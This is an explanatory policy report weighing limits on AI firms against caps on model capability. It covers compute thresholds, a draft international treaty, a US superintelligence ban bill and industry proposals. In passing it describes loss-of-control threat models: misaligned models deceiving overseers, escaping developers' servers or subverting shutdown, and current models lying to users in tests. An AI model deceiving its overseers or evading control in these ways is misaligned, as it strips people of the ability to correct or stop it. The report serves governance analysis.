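# Limits on AI firms or limits on AI capabilities: which better reduces catastrophic risk?

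## What are the two kinds of limit, and which catastrophes are they meant to prevent?

Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed two broad ways to lower the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. One is to limit what AI companies may own, how large they may grow, and what they may do with their own systems. The other is to limit how much computing power may go into training AI models and which abilities the models may have.

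A limit on firms could bar cloud companies (firms that rent out computing power from their data centres, as Amazon and Microsoft do) from owning companies that develop AI models. A limit on capabilities could instead bar anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The ownership rule would break up some of the largest firms in the world, but each developer that came out of the break-up could still train as powerful a model as it could pay for. The compute rule would hold every firm to the same training limit without changing who owns it. A government could adopt both rules.

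Most of these measures are still proposals. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but what they would do about AI was still unclear at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

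### Limits on firms

A structural restriction is a rule that limits an AI firm's ownership and organisation, its scale, or its activities.

The main ownership rule is structural separation, which bars one firm from owning two stages of a supply chain. For AI, that chain runs from chips through data centres and cloud computing to models and applications. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives two examples: keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper, sets out a more exact version, in which a company that develops AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, chip factories or power plants, or the cloud and chip design businesses that go with them. It could still buy computing power from a cloud company.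 Alphabet would probably have to sell Google Cloud along with its chip and data centre divisions, and Microsoft would have to spin out Azure, its cloud business.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, included a similar rule in her National AI Charter Act framework of October 2026. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business, modelled on national bank charters, according to her office's release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Chartered companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud and its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026), *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style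 Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Company boards would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to them. As of late November, Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill.

Rules on scale limit how big a firm or its facilities may become. Jayapal's framework comes close to such a rule. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself, while a smaller one could get its charter from a new federal authority. Companies could still legally grow past $1 billion, but approval would be harder to get. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt new data centre development until federal safeguards exist, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data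 Center Moratorium Act*. The bill is a borderline case because it limits the industry's physical growth, but a long halt would probably hold back the models too, since data centres supply the computing power for training.

Rules on activities limit what a firm does, especially with its own models. Their most obvious target is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the firm, whether or not the public has access to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Another example is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. A rule could forbid these uses or allow them only under supervision. Jayapal's framework would also keep chartered companies out of search, social media, retail, banking and pharmaceuticals,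 though this restriction could also be classed as a limit on ownership.

### Limits on models

A capability limit restricts how capable a model may be. It can name abilities directly or use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and tends to rise with ability. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), training compute is fairly easy to measure and developers can forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

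A compute cap makes that number a limit that no one may exceed. The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act is milder, because developers may legally exceed it. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. Koessler and colleagues describe thresholds of this sort as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

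A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model becomes subject to extra safeguards, a pause or a ban. The developer or a regulator defines the level in advance, such as enough skill to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and the developer then tests the model against it. Work continues as before unless the model reaches that level, in which case the developer must do what the rule prescribes before going further. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published rules of this type, but as company policies, not laws.

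How much harm a model does depends not only on its capabilities but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI with anything like that confidence, so practical decisions rely mostly on capability thresholds.

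The strictest capability limit is an outright ban, which applies no matter what safeguards are in place. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, would impose one. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals set different thresholds.

Limits of either kind fall mainly on frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Ball and Ramakrishnan put their number in the United States at five to ten in 2025. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A firm that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. After publishing the weights, a firm can do neither for the copies that other people hold, so a rule that works through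 the developer has to take effect before release.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Proposed laws have set different thresholds for catastrophe. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, concerned mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress that year would let the government block a model that risked causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Harm on this scale or far greater could come from misuse by outsiders, loss of control, or concentration of power.

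Misuse by outsiders means that someone other than the developer uses a model to do great harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, and one with unprecedented abilities for cyberattack. Capability limits address this risk most directly, because the outsider depends on the model's help. If no available model can give that help, or if the developer had to build in effective safeguards before release, the attempt fails at the start. Breaking up the company that owns the model changes who profits from it but not what a user can do with it.

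Theft is an exception. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a foreign adversary stealing a powerful algorithmic secret from a developer with poor security, then building very powerful models of its own. A rule about the firm's conduct addresses that poor security more directly than a rule about any one model.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. A capability limit is again the most direct remedy, because a system that cannot deceive or escape its overseers will not do so, whoever owns it. But the timing is harder than with misuse. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties would arise during training. They also describe a firm using a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) to create new models or monitor the firm's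 cybersecurity. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent this, so either the capability limit has to apply during training or an activity rule has to govern internal deployment. The activity rule would leave the model's abilities in place but remove some of its opportunities to use them.

Concentration of power means that a firm, a state or a small group uses AI to gain power that no one else can check. This may happen even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Structural restrictions act most directly on this route, since the danger lies in who holds the system. Separation keeps one firm from controlling both clouds and models, and activity rules can stop a developer from keeping its best model for its own advantage. A capability limit acts less directly. It reduces how much power AI can give anyone, but it does not determine who gets that power. Structural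 restrictions bind only firms, however, so splitting up companies does little if the group gaining unchecked power is the government that wrote the rules.

The proposals cover some of these routes more than others. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 names cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Neither list includes concentration of power.

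Proposals for structural separation may not be meant to prevent catastrophe at all. *After the AI Crash* recommends separation to make a financial crash less likely, on the grounds that independent cloud and chip companies would have less incentive to subsidise AI development. Jayapal's stated reason is that chip and cloud companies should not control the models that depend on them, which is closer to the worry about concentrated power. Her framework deals with dangerous models through a different provision, federal testing and approval before release. These arguments don't show whether separation would also reduce misuse or loss of control.

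### Whom a rule covers and what it limits

Whom a rule covers is a separate question from what it limits. Coverage depends on a legal test, or trigger. An entity-based trigger is based on features of the firm. The sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the past calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Some US state laws already use a revenue test. A model-based trigger is based on features of the model. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Either kind of trigger can be combined with any requirement, from a published safety plan to a ban.

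Coverage and limit can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Limits the firm | Limits the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers firms** | Jayapal's charter framework: an AI company may own infrastructure or AI systems, not both (proposal, not yet a bill) | Anthropic's draft bill: for the largest developers, a judge could halt a model that poses a near-term catastrophic risk (private draft) |
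| **Covers models** | EU AI Act: above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must test the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure (law) | Cantwell's framework: developers of systems able to cause catastrophic harm must pass an independent audit of safeguards before release (proposal) |

Some measures don't fit neatly into one category. Anthropic's trigger depends on both the firm and the model. It covers developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The EU law limits firms only loosely, since it sets obligations for providers but doesn't cap their size or ownership. Cantwell's framework delays a release until the safeguards are in place, rather than banning any ability outright. Other proposals limit both firms and capabilities. For example, a Senate draft of September 2026 would place a duty of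 care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

An objection to a rule's coverage may not apply to its limit. If training compute were a poor way to pick out dangerous models, that would count against the EU's trigger, even though the EU's duties don't cap any model's abilities. A legislator could accept the objection, cover firms by their spending instead, and still hold those firms to a strict capability threshold. A proposal can also be exact about the limit but vague about the coverage. Jayapal's framework would bar a chartered company from owning both infrastructure and AI systems, but it does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, so nobody can yet tell which businesses would have to split.

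## How would a limit on model capability work?

A capability limit has to specify how capable a model may be and who will stop developers from exceeding that level. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on both. A draft treaty would send inspectors into data centres around the world, a bill in the US Congress would threaten offenders with prison, and OpenAI's plan so far relies on agreement among companies.

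### A compute cap enforced through chips

The most detailed plan for a compute cap is the November 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks.

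The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and the coalition would monitor them. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without approval. Companies could keep running models they already have, because the draft restricts training and is meant to preserve the economic value of existing AI.

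The plan checks compliance with these numbers by tracking chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The coalition would first find existing chips. Intelligence and police agencies would trace them through the supply chain, require owners to report them, look for unusual power consumption, carry out inspections and listen to whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because their supply chain is concentrated.

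Scher and colleagues reject two cheaper schemes, which would track only new chips or ask owners to register their chips voluntarily. Tracking only new chips would miss the existing ones, which could be enough to train a dangerous system even if they became a small share of the total. Under a voluntary register, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Owners would then have to keep any group of chips more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 data centre chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. At first, they would need continuing physical access. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that later inspections could be less intrusive.

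Rough arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. At a realistic training rate of 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but about four years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the range that requires approval, but could hardly reach the level the draft prohibits.

The chip rules would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take just over 10^22 after four years, and the owner of those sixteen chips could reach it in about two weeks. A sudden discovery could make this happen sooner. By the same estimate, the transformer,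 the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven.

The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence on them. Inspectors would also check that the mid-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of prohibited research.

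These measures are designed to catch secret cheating. If a country broke the rules openly or never signed, the coalition would use export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, followed by diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If that failed, its members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the country's AI project. The restrictions on AI development would end only when it was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) has a years-long record of success.

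Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to their plan, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up. They also acknowledge that, because the plan lets countries keep their chips, a government that broke out of the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could stretch the time needed to build it to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI.

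The plan also assumes that progress will keep requiring huge amounts of training compute. Scher and colleagues already saw signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question. Perhaps the most serious problem is that, before the cap takes effect, a developer could train a model that is dangerous simply to run. Limiting later training wouldn't remove that danger, so governments would also have to control the use of models, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but expected every delay to weaken it.

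### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would directly prohibit any person or company in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and introduced it with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September.

The definition's threshold rose in those three weeks. The early summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, the bill's text covered systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.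 The change matters because, under the earlier wording, a developer could plausibly have argued about whether existing models already matched people across a "broad range" of tasks.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This second test applies whatever the system's aims, so even a perfectly obedient model would be illegal if it could do this.

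The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. So although the bill bans an ability, its pause still relies on a training compute threshold, set at ten times the draft treaty's cap. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

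Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. If regulators read the deception clause literally, it could cover models already in use, since Scher and colleagues cite several tests in which current models lied to their users.

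Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and forces it to dissolve permanently. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

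Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled both chambers (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it after the new Congress convenes in January.

Its chances should be better then, because Democrats won back the House and Senate. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if that happened. But President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", so a veto seems likely. Some people who worry about superintelligence don't support the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy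 group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Thresholds tied to safeguards

Some AI companies want limits that would move as safety work progresses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay proposing that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wrote that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring and safety, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

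Pachocki wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

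Suppose the passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given each token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

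A capability limit based on perplexity would set a minimum score, since lower scores are better. For example, developers might agree not to train a model that scored below a certain number on an agreed set of texts until they had met an agreed monitoring standard. One advantage over a compute cap is that perplexity measures a result of training, so it would still fall if a new algorithm made a model better at predicting text without using more computation.

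OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities, which could loosen as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal appeared on 30 November in a post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI chose monitoring because it has found that this gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

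Altman and Brockman say that even a fully aligned AI system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On this view, a developer that solved alignment would still need a limit.

The proposal leaves out much of what a working rule would need. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. He left both that limit and the milestones for exceeding it to a future industry standard. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some kinds of progress.

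OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might collectively agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would eventually come under an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits. The 2026 proposal is clearer about what to measure but gives much less detail about who would check.

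Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own proposals on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants Congress to write them into law. He called them "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and they have five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
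- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block those it found unsafe.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access that employees have.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
- The law would stop a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds unless its safeguards had improved to match.

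Only the last of these is fully a capability limit, and it is conditional. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a rule that would tie the pace of development to progress in safeguards. A company that kept improving its safeguards could keep building more capable models indefinitely. The government's power to block an unsafe model could limit capability in a similar way. The risk assessments and embedded evaluators only supply information.

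The waiting period is really a rule about the firm's activities, since the company could have the model and use it for other work. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compared it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The waiting period is meant to keep automated AI research from accelerating out of control.

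Amodei opposes a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Casar replied the same evening that Congress must ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. They disagree partly about what should happen when a model reaches the limit. Amodei's rules would let a developer with good enough safeguards continue, while Casar's bill would ban superintelligence regardless of safeguards.

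### The case for limiting capability

The case for capability limits begins with the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that no government would accept such a risk in nuclear power or national security. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower could still support a threshold with safeguards, but would have much less reason to accept a treaty that halts progress for decades.

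If a model above some capability level is dangerous in anyone's hands, a limit at that level covers a giant company, a start-up and a government laboratory alike, and lawmakers don't have to predict which of them will reach it first. A shared limit also makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. A News reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and that OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors. If every developer had to stop at the same point, a cautious one would lose less by stopping. Companies could still compete in other ways, and OpenAI regards competition as a check on concentration of power.

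This step holds only if the rule applies to everyone who could build such a model, and most of the proposals would not. The Sanders-Casar bill would bind people and companies in the United States. OpenAI's limits would bind only the developers that agreed to them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

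There are several ways to fill the gap. Scher and colleagues would extend the agreement to the whole world and enforce it. The Sanders-Casar bill would make international agreements to ban superintelligence an aim of US policy, although Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home before such an agreement exists. Amodei would instead try to hold China back by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres from China and protecting model weights from theft, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). American companies could then slow down without losing their lead. His plan depends on the controls working, and it may be hard to pursue alongside a treaty that needs the two rivals to cooperate.

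Supporters also argue that a single limit reduces both misuse and loss of control, because the two dangers often depend on the same abilities. A model that is very good at breaking into computer systems is useful to a criminal, and the same skill would help a misaligned model escape its developer's servers.

A general limit, such as a compute cap or a perplexity floor, relies on dangerous abilities rising along with the quantity being measured. If a developer could train a small model that was excellent at designing viruses and poor at everything else, a general limit might miss it. A ban on named abilities would catch that model if legislators had named the ability and testers could find it. A general limit would also hold back useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and has stressed that his bill would not pause all AI systems.

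Both kinds of limit also have to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so they conclude that governments should set the limit conservatively low. A legislator who expects clear warning signs could wait longer and set the limit higher.

An alternative is to let capabilities grow and build better defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They suggest that biological weapons may be one of the technologies that favour attackers. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, there could be a period when AI can carry out attacks but nobody has yet used it to secure the systems being attacked. The argument for a limit is weaker for threats that defenders can prepare for in time.

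Finally, a limit gives researchers more time for safety work. This helps only if capabilities stay roughly where they are, which is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as computation. Safety researchers must also be able to make progress without more capable models to study. And a government or industry body must be willing to keep the limit in place until the work is done, however much money companies could make by exceeding it.

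The time this work needs depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei's waiting period would give researchers two or three months to test each new model and improve security. Pachocki's limits would last until developers could monitor their models well enough. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they think researchers will get only one try at alignment. Researchers can test their methods on AI systems too weak to take over, but they can't be sure the methods will work on a system strong enough to do so, and a failure there could be irreversible.

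Some researchers think a much shorter halt could be enough, because AI systems could do most of the safety research, perhaps matching ten years of human work within a year. Scher and colleagues accept that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed this way. But the early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. The plan also requires AI systems that are already aligned or that can do useful work under human control without being aligned. Scher and colleagues think each of these is unlikely and call the plan "an irresponsible gamble". If they are wrong, a limit lasting a few years could achieve most of what they want from one lasting decades.

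## Can capability be measured and held below a limit?

A capability limit works only if regulators can tell how capable a model is and developers can't reach the same ability in a way the limit doesn't cover. Regulators could count a model's training compute, test it for particular abilities, or score how well it predicts text. All three measures have become less reliable since legislators first wrote compute thresholds into law.

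### What training compute no longer shows

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how developers predicted the results with "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. A regulator who knew the size of a planned training run could roughly forecast the result, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs.

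OpenAI weakened the link between training compute and capability in September 2024 when it released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Many people had instead expected its next leading model to use far more training compute than GPT-4. OpenAI trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1 was much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them at both, and it almost certainly used less training compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill.

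Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably built it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Epoch AI thinks the scores would hardly have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining.

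Part of o1's improvement came from computation done while answering, so two customers can get different levels of ability from the same model if one lets it compute for longer. A limit on training compute does not restrict this, nor does it cover tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes a model a much better programmer by connecting it to other software.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, a method called distillation. This takes much less computation than learning the same things from raw text. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. Most rules count only the small model's own training run. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, originally covered distilled models too, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026, according to Maldonado's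 *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models each handle part of a task. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss such a system even if the system were as dangerous as a single large model. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, also names distributed computing as a challenge for such rules.

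Even the amount of computation used to train a model is open to argument, because legislators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the computation that produced artificial training data, and any learning a model does after release. The EU counts the computation behind artificial data, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not. Developers would have reason to choose whichever method gave the lowest total. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI rules in 2023, compare this to splitting up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which US banks must report them.

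Large training runs still matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to this growth, but finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability.

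In 2026, high training compute is good evidence that a model is powerful, but low training compute is weak evidence that it isn't. Training compute may still be good enough for a first filter, which is how Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute thresholds. The weak evidence at low compute is a more serious problem for a cap, because a dangerous model that stays under the cap is legal.

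### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Even if every developer obeyed a compute cap and counted compute in the same way, the cap would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms. It estimates that together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year. A cap stops developers from using better hardware or more money to do larger training runs, but they can still improve their algorithms.

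If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a training run at the cap after t years is worth

effective compute = cap × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a fixed compute cap allows 9 times the original effective compute after two years. At 6x a year, it allows 36 times. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to divide the cap by the same factor every year.

Researchers disagree widely about g. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to the performance of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of a little under 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

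Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, got about 6x. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share the same training method. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

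The result depends heavily on k. The estimate is about 4x a year from the Llama 2 family alone and about 20x from Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, so their figure omits one of the main ways to get more ability from a small training run.

Their capability scale also gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on training compute might slow progress. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimates, a fixed cap would slow progress by a little under half, and two years under it would still bring about as much improvement as there was from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

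The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. For each of several capability levels, it measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted across levels by the author's judgement was about 60x. The author expects roughly 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

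| Yearly gain | Estimate | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Time until a capability needs 100 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 256 times | 1.7 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

The last column matters for the draft treaty, where the cap is 100 times the level below which anyone may train without approval.

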